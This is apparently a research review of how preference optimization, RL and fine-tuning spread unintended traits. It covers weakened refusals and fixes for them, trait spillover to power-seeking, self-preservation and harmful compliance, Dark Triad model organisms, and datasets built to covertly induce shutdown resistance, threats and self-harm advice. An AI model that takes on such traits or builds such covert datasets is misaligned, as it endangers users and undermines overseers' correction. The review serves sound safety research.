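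$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\,M_\theta + \lambda\,(s^+ - s^-)\right).$$

Here $M_\theta$ is the expression in square brackets in the ordinary DPO loss, $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the trait scores of the chosen and rejected answers, and $\lambda$ sets the strength. Each pair's gradient is proportional to $\sigma$ of minus the total in parentheses. At the start of training $M_\theta$ is zero, so this factor is 0.5 in ordinary DPO. Suppose the chosen answer is the more flattering one and the added term equals 2. The factor then falls to 0.12, and the pair has about a quarter of its usual effect. If the rejected answer is the more flattering one, the added term is -2 and the factor rises to 0.88. A negative $\lambda$ reverses these changes and strengthens the trait.

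To protect refusals, Bhalla and colleagues built a refusal direction from the model before DPO and projected every answer onto it. Filtering dropped the 5% of pairs in which the rejected answer looked most like a refusal relative to the chosen one. Reward shaping used a negative $\lambda$ to strengthen refusals. Each cell below gives the rate of harmful responses, then the share of harmless requests that the model answered.

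| Model | Before DPO | Ordinary DPO | DPO with filtering | DPO with reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% / 88.8% | 21.7% / 98.8% | 15.6% / 96.0% | 4.0% / 84.4% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 12.0% / 89.6% | 13.2% / 98.0% | 5.8% / 93.2% | 1.4% / 80.4% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 9.0% / 90.0% | 14.3% / 100% | 5.1% / 97.6% | 3.4% / 96.4% |
| Tulu 3 70B | 7.4% / 88.4% | 19.7% / 97.6% | 5.0% / 94.0% | 0.3% / 85.6% |

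Filtering brought Llama's harmful responses back to where they had been before DPO and took the other models below that level, while all four still answered more harmless requests than before DPO. Reward shaping reduced harmful responses further, but three of the models refused more harmless requests than they originally had. With either method, average scores on a set of reasoning and math tests stayed within about one percentage point of ordinary DPO. For the two smaller models, the table shows the best of several settings, which may overstate the benefit. For the two larger ones, Bhalla and colleagues tried only one setting of each method.

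The success of filtering is also better evidence for the audit than the drop in refusals was. If refusals had weakened only because almost any fine-tuning weakens them, removing one pair in twenty should hardly have mattered. (Tulu learned from a different preference dataset, so its results support the remedy but don't test the audit of Dolci.)

Steering was harder to get right. When Bhalla and colleagues applied it to the chosen answers, Tulu still gave harmful responses 17.9% of the time, compared with 19.7% after ordinary DPO. Applying it to the rejected answers lowered the rate to 8.8%. Inoculation prompting did not consistently improve refusals, although it had helped in an earlier test in which the researchers planted traits such as overconfidence in 5% of the data.

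They had much less success with the four narrow behaviors:

| Behavior | Before DPO | Ordinary DPO | Best attempt at prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the benchmark | 8% | 25% | 23% |
| Crudeness of fan fiction (rating) | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 |
| Broken links (total) | 37 | 412 | 354 |
| Praise for physics questions (rating) | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 |

Only the reduction in broken links was statistically reliable, and there were still more than nine times as many broken links as before DPO. Tests with 100 prompts can easily miss a modest improvement. The drop in praise for physics questions reversed 44% of the rise, so it might hold up in a larger test.

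The cases where filtering failed are more informative. After Bhalla and colleagues removed the cluster of pairs about benchmarks, the model named the benchmark 28% of the time, slightly more often than with the full dataset. Removing the fan-fiction cluster left the crudeness rating at 3.91. They also removed 9,732 pairs with links in the chosen answer, almost 4% of the dataset, but most of the broken links remained. Apparently, the pairs where the audit had found these behaviors were not their main source.

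Bhalla and colleagues suspect that correlated behaviors are the cause. They found a much larger cluster of crude fan fiction in the supervised data, so the model could already write it, and any preference pair that favored fan fiction in general could have led the model to produce it. Length and flattery pose the same problem. A prediction can be correct for a different reason than the one it was based on, and in that case deleting the suspicious examples won't help.

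The same problem appeared when they tried to remove one formatting habit at a time. With most methods, training against bold text also reduced emoji, tables, horizontal lines and dashes. Using autoencoder features made the change more specific but removed less of the targeted habit. Narrow changes seem possible when the data contains enough of a clearly distinct trait. Bhalla and colleagues gave the model a more poetic style by using reward shaping on only the 2.4% of pairs with creative writing in the chosen answer. Its score on a creative-writing benchmark rose, and its answers to other prompts stayed nearly the same.

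### Traits that spread with the reward

Reinforcement learning usually has no fixed set of answers to audit, because the model writes its own. A trait that is common among high-reward answers will spread as those answers become more likely, even if the reward doesn't depend on it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how a trait's average changes from one generation to the next.

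Let $s$ be an answer's trait score and $T$ the average score over the model's answers. Let $\omega$ be the factor by which a training step multiplies an answer's probability, and $\Delta s$ any change in the score of that same answer. The new average is the old model's average of $\omega(s + \Delta s)$. Since $\omega$ averages to 1, subtracting the old average leaves

$$\Delta T = \text{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s].$$

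The first term, selection, is positive if the answers that gain probability tend to show more of the trait. The second, transmission, matters only if the same answer can get a different score after the step. It is zero for a score that depends only on the text, but it can be nonzero for a score based on the model's activations, because training changes them.

Suppose a model gives four answers to a math problem equally often, and the reward depends only on correctness:

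| Answer | Probability before | Probability after | $\omega$ | Flattery score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, flattering | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Correct, flattering (different wording) | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Correct, plain | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Wrong, plain | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0 |

The average of $\omega s$ is 0.6 and the average of $s$ is 0.5, so the selection term is 0.1. Flattery rises from 50% to 60% of answers although nobody rewarded it. Now suppose the score is a projection of the activations, and the step also lowers the score of flattering answers from 1 to 0.8. The transmission term is then -0.12, so the average score falls by 0.02 even though the model flatters more often.

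Soubki and colleagues first tested the equation on a model with 500 million parameters, which they trained to answer multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question included a suggestion from the user, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was right. When the suggestions were right at least half the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test questions. When they were right 10% or 25% of the time, or when training included no suggestions, wrong suggestions had almost no effect on the trained model. The sum of the selection terms over 100 training steps came within 0.033 of the measured change in copying, on a scale where 1 means the model always copies the suggestion.

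In a second experiment, they trained a 2-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and tracked 15 sparse autoencoder features. They froze the layers that determine these features, so transmission was zero. For the ten features that were related to correctness at the start, the predicted and measured changes per step had a correlation of 0.98 and a slope of 1.02.

When training could change every layer, transmission became important for some features. The average size of transmission was 55% of the observed change for features initially associated with correct answers, and 2% for those associated with wrong answers. For one feature, selection raised the feature's average by about 0.10 in the first three steps, while transmission lowered it by about 0.15. A developer who monitored only that average would have thought the answers were moving away from the feature, even though training was favoring answers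 that had more of it.

The Price equation is true of any training step by definition, so its two sides must agree apart from sampling error. Calculating $\omega$ also requires the model after the step. These close matches are therefore not successful forecasts, and Soubki and colleagues present the equation as a way to account for changes, not to predict them.

Combining it with the tilt formula does give a rough forecast, however. In that formula $\omega$ is $\exp(r/\beta)/Z$, so if the rewards are small relative to $\beta$ and the trait score depends only on the text,

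$$\Delta T \approx \frac{\text{Cov}(r, s)}{\beta}.$$

A developer can estimate this covariance before training by sampling answers from the starting model and scoring each for reward and the trait. The results on suggestions fit what the covariance would predict. When a question has four options, a suggestion that is right half the time beats guessing, so following it correlates with reward, while one that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess.

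The 15 features fit it too, at least in direction. Features associated with correct answers before training generally rose, those associated with wrong answers generally fell, and the five unrelated features mostly stayed near their starting levels. The size of the change was harder to predict. Most of the features leveled off after three to five steps, although the model kept getting better at math.

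The developer also has to choose which traits to score. Formatting would be a sensible first choice, since *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that the changes in a model's features were small, gradual, and mostly related to formatting. The covariance can be computed only for prompts that have a reward. If the reward is based on whether answers to math problems are correct, the developer can measure whether correct solutions tend to be flattering, but not whether the trained model will flatter someone who asks for an opinion on a business plan.

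## Forecasting how training one trait moves twenty-three others

A covariance shows how one trait should change along with a reward, but a developer would like to predict changes in many traits at once, and for supervised fine-tuning too. Hunter and colleagues trained three models toward one of 24 traits at a time, measured the changes in the other 23, and compared several ways of forecasting them.

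### Measuring the spillover

Some of the traits are ordinary virtues and vices, such as cooperation and spitefulness. Others, such as power-seeking and claiming to be sentient, come from AI safety, and a few are habits of thought, such as overconfidence. For each trait, Hunter and colleagues had a language model, usually Claude Sonnet 4.6, write two answers to each question, one that showed the trait strongly and one that hardly did. They used 50 questions per trait for training and at least 100 others for testing.

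They induced each trait in four ways: a system prompt telling the model to show it, eight examples of it in the prompt, LoRA fine-tuning on the 50 strong answers, and reinforcement learning with an LLM judge's rating of the trait as the reward. They used Qwen3.5-9B, its base model, and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B, but did not try system prompts on the base model or examples in the prompt on Nemotron.

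The judge discarded answers that gave no evidence about a trait and rated the others from 0 to 100. The spillover from trait $A$ to trait $B$ is

$$S(A \to B) = \frac{\bar{\ell}_B^{\,\text{after}} - \bar{\ell}_B^{\,\text{before}}}{\sigma_B}, \qquad \ell = \log\frac{q}{1-q}, \qquad q = \frac{\text{rating} + 0.5}{101}.$$

The bars denote averages over the test questions for $B$, and $\sigma_B$ is the standard deviation of $\ell$ across all questions and all versions of the model produced by the same method. The logarithm stretches the ends of the scale. If $\sigma_B$ is 2, a rise from 2 to 10 is a spillover of 0.76, while a rise from 20 to 40 is a spillover of 0.48. With the same $\sigma_B$, a spillover of 0.84 would take a rating of 10 to about 38.

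If a question about narcissism also elicits power-seeking, the model can learn power-seeking directly from the answers, which will look like spillover from narcissism training. To reduce this problem, Hunter and colleagues rated every reference answer on all the other traits, removed questions whose two answers also differed clearly on more than one of them, and wrote replacements. This can't remove all the overlap, because traits such as power-seeking and self-preservation are related in meaning, and answers written to sound narcissistic may also be curt or overconfident. Part of the measured spillover therefore comes from the model learning other traits that the answers already display.

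They also excluded 24 of the 240 runs because training had barely moved the target trait. Supervised fine-tuning failed to make either Qwen3.5-9B or Nemotron more agreeable or more caring toward users or animals, perhaps because these models already scored high. The results therefore provide little evidence about the side effects of training a model to be kinder, which developers are more likely to attempt than training it to be spiteful. In the runs that worked, the average change in the other traits was typically about a quarter of the change in the target trait.

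### Which forecasts came closest

The table gives the rank correlation between each forecast and the spillover from supervised fine-tuning.

| Basis of the forecast | What it requires | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Same fine-tuning on the other two models | Training other models | 0.71 |
| System prompt asking for the trait | The untrained model and a named trait | 0.58 |
| Drift (average effect of training on other traits) | Many earlier runs on the same model | 0.58 |
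| Reinforcement learning toward the same trait | Training the same model another way | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Descriptions of the traits and tests | up to 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on neutral data | Three runs per model | 0.34 |
| Human personality correlations | Published psychology and Claude's estimates | 0.32 |
| Qwen3.5-9B's forecast of its own changes | The untrained model | 0.23 |
| Symmetry (the effect of $B$ on $A$) | A run on every trait of concern | 0.18 |

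Putting eight examples in the prompt gave a correlation of 0.67 for the base model but only 0.16 for the instruction-tuned Qwen3.5-9B. A base model continues whatever pattern it is given, so it may treat examples much like training data. Qwen3.5-9B seems to have kept its usual behavior, since the examples failed to move the target trait in 6 of 24 cases, compared with 2 of 24 for the base model.

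The best forecast came from other models, which is encouraging for developers who could try a dataset on a small model before training a large one. All three models learned from the same 50 answers, so they may have agreed because they picked up the same incidental features of the text. If so, screening the data could in principle find the cause. But two of the three models are closely related, so the agreement may look more general than it is.

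Mukherjee and colleagues provide independent support, since the line they fitted between two subjects was similar across most of their five models. One exception was OLMo 3 7B, which had a slope of 0.16 when trained on unsafe advice about extreme sports and tested on medical questions, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models. The line also depends on which layers the developer trains. Training only the last few layers of a Qwen model gave a flatter line for unsafe advice in all ten pairs of subjects, so a trial run should update the same layers as the real one.

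Claude could read the trait definitions, test questions and rubrics, but saw no results. Hunter and colleagues asked it to reason from various theories, including the persona account, but none clearly beat letting it choose its own approach. The models' forecasts about themselves were even weaker than Claude's. The base model (0.25) did no worse than its instruction-tuned version, which gives little evidence that a model has privileged knowledge of how training will change it.

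The highest correlation a forecast could reach here is well below 1, because Hunter and colleagues ran each condition only once, so chance differences between runs count as forecasting errors. The fine-tuning was also very short. The Qwen models trained for about six or seven steps, on 50 examples in batches of eight, and Nemotron needed three passes through the data to show any measurable change. The results may therefore miss side effects that can appear late in training, such as emergent misalignment. The choice of judge is a smaller concern, because a second LLM judge's ratings of 1,200 answers had a correlation of 0.92 with the first's. However, the researchers only spot-checked the ratings against human opinion.

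### Changes that come with any training

If training on three other traits changed flattery by 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the drift forecast for the next dataset is 0.5, whatever that dataset contains.

So drift can identify which of a model's traits move easily, but it can't help a developer choose between two datasets. The correlation of 0.58 doesn't reflect this limitation, because it pools all pairs of traits, and a forecast can score well just by predicting which traits move more than others. A researcher could test whether a forecast distinguishes between datasets by subtracting the drift from both the forecast and the result, then correlating what remains.

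In Qwen3.5-9B, the drift made the model more likely to claim sentience (+0.72) and comply with harmful requests (+0.56), and less caring toward the user (-0.99). Across all 24 traits, the drift correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the base model and Qwen3.5-9B, or 0.72 after allowing for a general pull toward the middle of the scale. Training on almost any of these datasets seems to have partly undone the training that turned the base model into an assistant. That would help explain why harmless data so often weakens refusals.

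Fine-tuning on neutral data moved the same three traits in the same directions, but by only 0.15, 0.15 and -0.34. The trait datasets must therefore have had something else in common, possibly the model that wrote the answers. In an earlier experiment, Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on answers that other models wrote without being asked to show any trait. Llama's traits shifted toward those of the model that had written the data, with a correlation of 0.90 for Qwen3-8B and 0.71 for GPT-4.1-mini. For Nemotron, the correlation was 0.38, no better than chance. A developer who buys or generates training data could get a rough forecast by testing the model that wrote it, without training anything.

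### A system prompt as a stand-in

Telling the original model to be narcissistic and then measuring its other traits requires no training. This method probably works because both the prompt and the fine-tuning draw on what the model has already learned about narcissists. If the model associates narcissism with a desire for power, either one should bring out both. The spillover from system prompts was also consistent between the two models tested, with a correlation of 0.83.

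A prompt can't reproduce drift because it doesn't change the weights, so the two forecasts should complement each other. If they had an ordinary correlation of 0.5 with each other and each had a correlation of 0.58 with the result, their best weighted sum would have a correlation of about 0.67 with the result.

The method fails when a model doesn't follow the instruction. In both models, the prompt asking for compliance with harmful requests barely increased compliance, but fine-tuning on 50 examples did increase it. Developers therefore can't use the method to forecast what else would change if a dataset taught the model to comply, which may be the case they worry about most.

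Training also changes what a model does by default, and this change partly persists when the instructions change. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests without a system prompt. It then accepted all of them, and still accepted 26.2% when a system prompt told it to refuse. The original model accepted only 76.1% when prompted to accept harmful requests.

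The developer also has to know which trait to ask for. Hunter and colleagues knew this because they had built each dataset around a named trait. For the dataset of old bird names, nobody would have known which instruction to give. A method that recovers a system prompt from the data, such as Hu and colleagues' SALVE, might supply the instruction, and the developer could then test the prompted model for side effects. But there may be no single prompt that describes what an ordinary mixture of customer-service chats teaches.

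### Harmless traits with harmful effects

Several traits that sound harmless or admirable raised worrying ones in all three models. The changes below are averages over the models.

| Trait in the fine-tuning data | Trait that increased | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be sentient | Self-preservation | +1.10 |
| Cooperation | Compliance with harmful requests | +0.84 |
| Willingness to take risks | Compliance with harmful requests | +0.65 |
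| Cooperation | Punitiveness | +0.62 |
| Rule-based ethics | Self-preservation | +0.57 |
| Ethics based on good character | Spitefulness | +0.56 |

The first result makes sense, since a character who claims to be conscious might well want to go on existing. The effects of training cooperation are harder to explain. Perhaps a cooperative model goes along with whatever a user wants, but that wouldn't make it more punitive. It also became less agreeable and less caring toward users (-0.52 for each), the opposite of what one would expect from a cooperative person.

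Some of this is probably drift. In Qwen3.5-9B, training on other traits raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.56 on average, so much of the 0.84 may not come from cooperation. The average drop in caring toward users after cooperation training was smaller than Qwen's drift of -0.99. The comparison is rough because it sets an average over three models against the drift of one. Still, a developer who saw only the 0.84 might replace the cooperation data with data that did nearly the same damage.

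Hunter and colleagues also tried a shortcut for finding such cases, but it worked poorly for supervised fine-tuning. A researcher would train a model to be spiteful, see which harmless traits changed, and expect training on those traits to affect spitefulness in a similar way. Training on spitefulness raised power-seeking by 0.43, but training on power-seeking raised spitefulness by only 0.12. Training on honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, but training on narcissism lowered honesty and humility by only 0.08.

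With reinforcement learning, symmetry predicted the spillover much better, with a correlation of 0.56. The covariance formula for small rewards may explain this. When the reward is the rating $s_A$ of trait $A$, trait $B$ should change by about $\text{Cov}(s_A, s_B)/\beta$. When the reward is $s_B$, trait $A$ should change by about $\text{Cov}(s_B, s_A)/\beta$, which is the same number. The match can't be exact because the two runs use different questions. In supervised fine-tuning, another model writes the answers, so how often the two traits occur together in the model's own answers matters less.

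This difference limits what a developer can predict about one method from the other. The spillover from reinforcement learning toward a trait predicted the spillover from supervised fine-tuning toward the same trait with a correlation of only 0.42. The best predictor of spillover from reinforcement learning was again the same training on other models, with a correlation of 0.63.

### Human personality as a guide

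In people, narcissism tends to go with a desire for power, and honesty with modesty. If models learned these associations from human writing, human psychology might predict how training one trait changes the others. Hunter and colleagues gave Claude the expected human correlations for 27 of the 276 pairs of traits, and Claude used them to estimate the rest, so the forecast is partly a test of Claude. The forecast's correlation with the measured changes was 0.32, no better than that of Claude's forecasts without any theory. For the pairs with the strongest human evidence, the correlation was 0.41.

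The forecast worked fairly well for changes in narcissism and power-seeking but not in self-preservation, where the correlation was -0.14. Self-preservation in a system that can be copied or shut down has no close human counterpart. Hunter and colleagues describe the forecast's correlation of 0.32 as about half of the predictable signal, because the models' own spillover tables correlated with one another at 0.69 on average. Measured by shared variance, the usual way to compare correlations, it is closer to a fifth.

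Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, found a more striking resemblance to people. They fine-tuned seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta on answers to personality questionnaires, using as few as 36 items, and tested them with a questionnaire that shared no items with the training data. The average scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, were:

| Training target | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
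|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.73 | 2.65 | 2.16 |
| Machiavellianism (cynical manipulation) | 4.22 | 3.60 | 3.86 |
| Narcissism | 3.81 | 3.69 | 3.36 |
| Psychopathy | 3.96 | 3.44 | 3.58 |

Whichever trait the training targeted, the models scored highest on Machiavellianism, and their psychopathy scores rose most. Predicting the average effect for each dataset would have been quite accurate. Training on the opposite answers lowered all three scores, so general drift from fine-tuning doesn't explain the changes. The effect also extended beyond questionnaires, as models trained on all three traits together approved of harmful actions in 44.3% of moral dilemmas where the harm was clearly unjustified, up from 22.3% before training.

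Lulla and colleagues compared these changes with data from 318 people and found similar patterns. For instance, narcissistic people and models trained on narcissism both described themselves as better at reading other people's feelings. But the human pattern for narcissism was weak, so a model's match with it means little. A formula fitted to some participants predicted the narcissism of others less accurately than guessing the average ($R^2$ of -0.09).

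### Opposite traits without opposite directions

In an earlier experiment on Qwen3-8B-Base, Hunter and colleagues measured how each training run shifted the model's average activation on 50 neutral prompts. Traits with opposite effects on behavior did not shift the activations in opposite directions. This was true even after subtracting the drift common to all the runs, which made up about 52% of the length of each shift.

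Two shifts that shared only this component would have a cosine of 0.52², or about 0.27. If their remaining components were exactly opposite, the cosine would be about -0.46. The lowest of the 276 cosines was 0.09.

Directions built from contrasting instructions can partly oppose each other. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, the directions for desirable traits, such as harmlessness, had cosines of -0.20 to -0.45 with those for undesirable ones, such as power-seeking. A projection difference computed before training can therefore show that a dataset leans away from a trait, but training on that dataset may not move the model's activations away from the trait.

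The same paper also found a dominant common shift. When it projected the changes from fine-tuning onto seven trait directions, a single axis accounted for 78.6% of the variation. In Llama and Gemma, harmless math problems and harmful medical advice shifted the activations in almost the same direction, but the medical advice shifted them further. In Mistral and Qwen, the two datasets also shifted the activations in different directions. The size of the shift along that single axis wasn't enough by itself to predict misalignment, because two Llama runs with equal shifts gave misaligned answers 4.0% and 29.2% of the time. The full set of seven projections did distinguish the two runs. Forecasts from activations should therefore subtract the shift caused by neutral data and use several trait directions.

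### Training as the choice of a character

Marks and colleagues use their persona account to forecast the effects of training. For each training example, they ask what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt, and predict that the model will become more like that character. If a developer wants a model to keep its system prompt secret, they predict that training it to deny having one will make it more willing to lie, whereas training it to say that it can't reveal the prompt should not.

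A strict version of this view treats fine-tuning as conditioning, which means that the model keeps the same stock of characters and gives more weight to those who fit the data. If training did nothing except select characters with trait $A$, its effects would have to be symmetrical, because

$$\frac{P(B \mid A)}{P(B)} = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(A)\,P(B)} = \frac{P(A \mid B)}{P(A)}.$$

Suppose 10% of the characters are narcissists, 20% seek power and 6% do both. Selecting the narcissists triples the share who seek power, from 20% to 60%. Selecting those who seek power also triples the share of narcissists, from 10% to 30%.

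The low symmetry of supervised fine-tuning is evidence against this strict version, which Marks and colleagues also consider too strong. The test isn't decisive, because a model learns from 50 whole answers, not just from the fact that someone is narcissistic. Those answers might suggest a narcissist who is also a confident expert, while answers about power might suggest a politician.

The looser version has some support. After subtracting drift, Hunter and colleagues found three clusters of traits that recurred in all three models and accounted for about half of the variance. One combines narcissism, power-seeking, risk-taking and flattery. Another sets kindness against punitiveness and spite, and the third combines honesty and humility with cooperation and rule-based ethics. These clusters roughly resemble human characters. But the looser version doesn't explain why supervised fine-tuning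 and reinforcement learning toward the same trait have different side effects. Hunter and colleagues conclude that it points in the right direction but is far from complete.

A defender could reply that the two methods use different answers, which imply different characters, and that may be true, but it makes the account less useful for forecasting. Forecasters have to describe the character before they know the results, because afterwards they can nearly always describe one who fits, including a cooperative character who is harsh toward people who don't cooperate.

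Zhao and colleagues offer a measurement, taken before training, that helps predict how widely a trained behavior will spread across prompts. They propose that a model has a default persona, which influences its behavior under every system prompt, and more local personas that particular prompts bring out. Training under a prompt close to the default should therefore change the model's behavior under all prompts. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B on four behaviors, such as flattery and mentioning goblins, under 15 system prompts each. Beforehand, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's activations from their usual position. The further a prompt moved them, the more the trained behavior stayed confined to that prompt, with average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

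They also changed the distance deliberately. They first trained a model to respond under a playful system prompt as it would with no system prompt, then trained it to flatter under the playful prompt. Without the first step, flattery was 26.0 percentage points more common under the training prompt than under others, and adding that step reduced the gap to 5.6 points. For goblins, the gap shrank only from 61.9 to 51.3 points. A developer can measure the distance without looking at the training answers, but it predicts only how widely the trained behavior will appear across prompts, not whether a cooperative model might become punitive.

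## Can people or language models foresee the effect by reading the data?

Reading a dataset requires no access to a model's weights or the results of earlier training runs. Famous cases are weak evidence of how much readers can foresee, because they became famous for being surprising. Before publishing their results, Betley and colleagues showed researchers a long list of real and other plausible results and asked how surprising each would be. In a passage quoted in Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025), they report that the researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the model's references to Hitler and its hostility to humans. Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment was predictable from the model's activations before fine-tuning, but someone reading the training data doesn't see those.

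Researchers knew of only a few dozen datasets with surprising side effects, too few to measure how well readers can predict these effects. Ye and colleagues automated the search and released 6,575 such datasets, each with about 150 examples. Together they cover eight behaviors: recommending self-harm, suggesting drinking and driving, threatening the user, resisting shutdown, talking like someone from the nineteenth century, reacting emotionally to criticism, steering people toward academic careers, and siding with a superior alien civilization against humanity.

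### Searching for data that surprises readers

Ye and colleagues wanted datasets that produce the behavior, look like ordinary training data, and give a reader no reason to expect the effect. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, on each dataset and asked it 75 to 96 test questions. Claude Opus 4.8 rated each answer 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1 for how clearly it showed the behavior. A dataset counted as producing the behavior if the average rating exceeded the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the model before fine-tuning and at least three answers scored above zero. Many of the test questions don't mention the behavior. For example, 48 of the 80 questions used to test for drinking and driving only ask for ideas about things like enjoying a commute or planning a night out.

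To measure how natural a dataset looks, GPT-5.6 Terra read two datasets side by side and judged which looked more like real training data for an assistant. Each dataset went through 16 such comparisons. A standard model of contests then assigned each dataset a strength $s$, chosen so that

$$P(\text{A looks more natural than B}) = \frac{s_A}{s_A + s_B}$$

fits the verdicts as closely as possible. Single verdicts were unreliable. When Terra saw the same pair in both orders and had a preference each time, it changed its mind in 42% of cases. Averaging over 16 comparisons removed most of this noise.

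Three versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna, Terra and Sol) each read the whole dataset and picked one of the eight behaviors. A dataset counted as more surprising when more of the models missed the intended behavior. In a harder version of the test, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote up to four predictions without seeing a list of behaviors.

Most of the computing went into an evolutionary search. Language models wrote descriptions of datasets and then the examples, and the program kept the most successful descriptions and altered them slightly for the next round. Other datasets came from a model trained by reinforcement learning to rewrite real answers, and from two techniques based on subliminal learning. Such a search tends to find data that scores well with its judge without having the desired properties, so Ye and colleagues used a judge that needed less compute during the search and then scored the results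 again with models not used in the search. Of 9,119 candidates, 6,575 passed.

All three versions of GPT-5.6 missed the intended behavior for 20% of the datasets in the collection. One of these, whose intended behavior concerns drinking and driving, consists of chatty questions about cooking and a child's arithmetic. A reply about baking raw sausages begins "Yes, that'll work perfectly! No problem at all!" After training on this dataset, the model showed the behavior at least faintly in 27 of 80 answers, and its average score was 0.22, compared with 0.10 before training.

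With hindsight, the cheerful reassurance looks like a plausible cause. Ye and colleagues had already rewritten an earlier version of this test because a model could score well by reassuring users about everything. But someone reading the recipes before training would have had to anticipate that the model would learn their tone, and that this tone would do harm on the topic of alcohol.

Many of the effects are small. For self-harm, threats and the nineteenth-century persona, the cheaper judge gave the candidates from the breeding search average scores of only 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer might not care if a forecaster missed an effect of this size.

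### Training other models, and the same model again

If a side effect depended on the quirks of one small model, no one could predict it from the data alone. Ye and colleagues therefore fine-tuned five other models on every dataset, two from Llama (1 and 3 billion parameters) and three from Qwen (4, 8 and 14 billion). For 72% of the datasets, the side effect appeared in all five. The share was 85% for the nineteenth-century persona and 55% for drinking and driving.

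Datasets with surprising effects were less likely to affect other models. When all three versions of GPT-5.6 had identified the behavior, 84% of datasets affected all five models, compared with 53% when none had. Some of the surprising effects may depend on accidental features of one model, as subliminal learning does. Some of the surprising datasets may also never have had much of an effect. A dataset that passed the test by luck would contain no clue for a reader to find and would not affect other models.

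Retraining gives some support to this explanation. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B again on each of 540 datasets from an extended version of the collection, which covers 18 behaviors. Only 66% met the requirements a second time. However, the original and new scores correlated at 0.96, and the datasets that failed had originally scored a little lower (a median of 0.089, against 0.103 for the rest). The size of an effect is therefore fairly stable from run to run, but many datasets are close enough to the threshold that they can land on either side of it. A forecaster would do better to predict the score than whether the dataset passes.

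The 72% may also overstate how well side effects carry over, because it counts any rise clearly above the untrained model's rate. Ye and colleagues later found that ordinary training data can cause such a rise for some behaviors. For the extended collection, they fine-tuned 40 models on random samples of ordinary data and required each dataset to score more than three standard deviations above those models' average. The transfer figures predate this stricter rule.

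Even under the stricter rule, 96% of the datasets that reproduced their intended behavior when retested also produced at least one other behavior, and the average was four. Resistance to shutdown appeared in 71% of them, endorsement of users' delusions in 68%, and arguments for racing ahead with AI in 56%, regardless of which behavior the search targeted. Gemma 4 wrote the examples in all of these datasets, so something in its writing may be partly responsible.

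### What researchers and a language model predicted

To find out how well people can predict these effects, Ye and colleagues recruited 25 machine-learning researchers. Each read nine datasets and chose one of the eight behaviors for each. One of the nine was an attention check whose examples openly showed a behavior. Ye and colleagues excluded the four participants who failed it. The other 21, mostly PhD students, made 168 predictions about 64 datasets. They first saw ten examples from each dataset and could open all 150. They looked beyond the first ten in 35% of cases and typically spent 2.6 minutes on a dataset.

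Ye and colleagues originally planned to count only the intended behavior as correct. After the study, they realized that many datasets have several effects, so they fine-tuned two more models on each of the 64 datasets and also accepted any behavior that appeared in both. Changing the scoring after collecting the answers is usually a reason for suspicion, but they report the results under both scoring rules. GPT-5.6 Sol, set to reason at length, was given the same test three times per dataset.

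| Who answered | Named any behavior the dataset induces | Named the intended behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50% | 12.5% |
| 21 researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |
| Always "resists shutdown" | 67% | 12.5% |

The last row uses the finding that 43 of the 64 datasets make the model resist shutdown. Someone who predicted shutdown resistance every time, without reading anything, would have beaten the researchers by about four points. The researchers had no way of knowing how common it was, and their answers were spread over many behaviors. Still, a score of 63% is no evidence that reading the data is better than knowing which side effects are common. On the stricter count, they scored about eight points above chance. The 95% confidence interval is about 14 points wide, so they probably learned something from the data, but not much.

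The language model's lead also shrinks, from 36 points above random choice to 19 above the constant answer. In its 192 attempts, it named the intended behavior 110 times. Of the other 82 answers, 64 were "resists shutdown", and 44 of these (69%) counted as correct, about the same rate as that answer would have had on datasets picked at random. This gives no evidence that the model could tell which datasets cause resistance to shutdown. "Resists shutdown" may just have been a default answer that worked well when the model found nothing else.

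Each of the eight behaviors was the target for exactly eight datasets, so always giving the same answer doesn't help in identifying the intended one. The model identified it 57% of the time and the researchers 21%, so the model read the data better. Part of the gap may come from how much each read, since the model saw all 150 examples.

The 57% doesn't measure the model's accuracy on datasets in general. For each behavior, Ye and colleagues picked two datasets that none of three GPT-5.6 versions (including Sol) had identified, two identified by only one version, two by exactly two, and two by all three. The three versions therefore average 50% on this selection, whatever their accuracy on the whole collection. The search had also favored data that language models misread, so an ordinary dataset might be easier.

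In other ways, the test was easier than a developer's task. The participants knew that every dataset had a side effect, and they chose from a list of eight. Claude Opus 4.8 had to make four guesses for each dataset in the whole collection without a list. One of its guesses fully matched the intended behavior for 19% of the datasets, and none matched even loosely for another 19%.

People and models tended to fail on the same data. The researchers were 24 points above chance on datasets that all three versions of GPT-5.6 had identified, and 5 points above chance on those that all three had missed. They also did better on the datasets that looked least natural (22 points above chance) than on the most natural ones (7 points). The researchers were right more often when they felt surer, so a developer who asks colleagues to review a dataset should also ask how sure they are.

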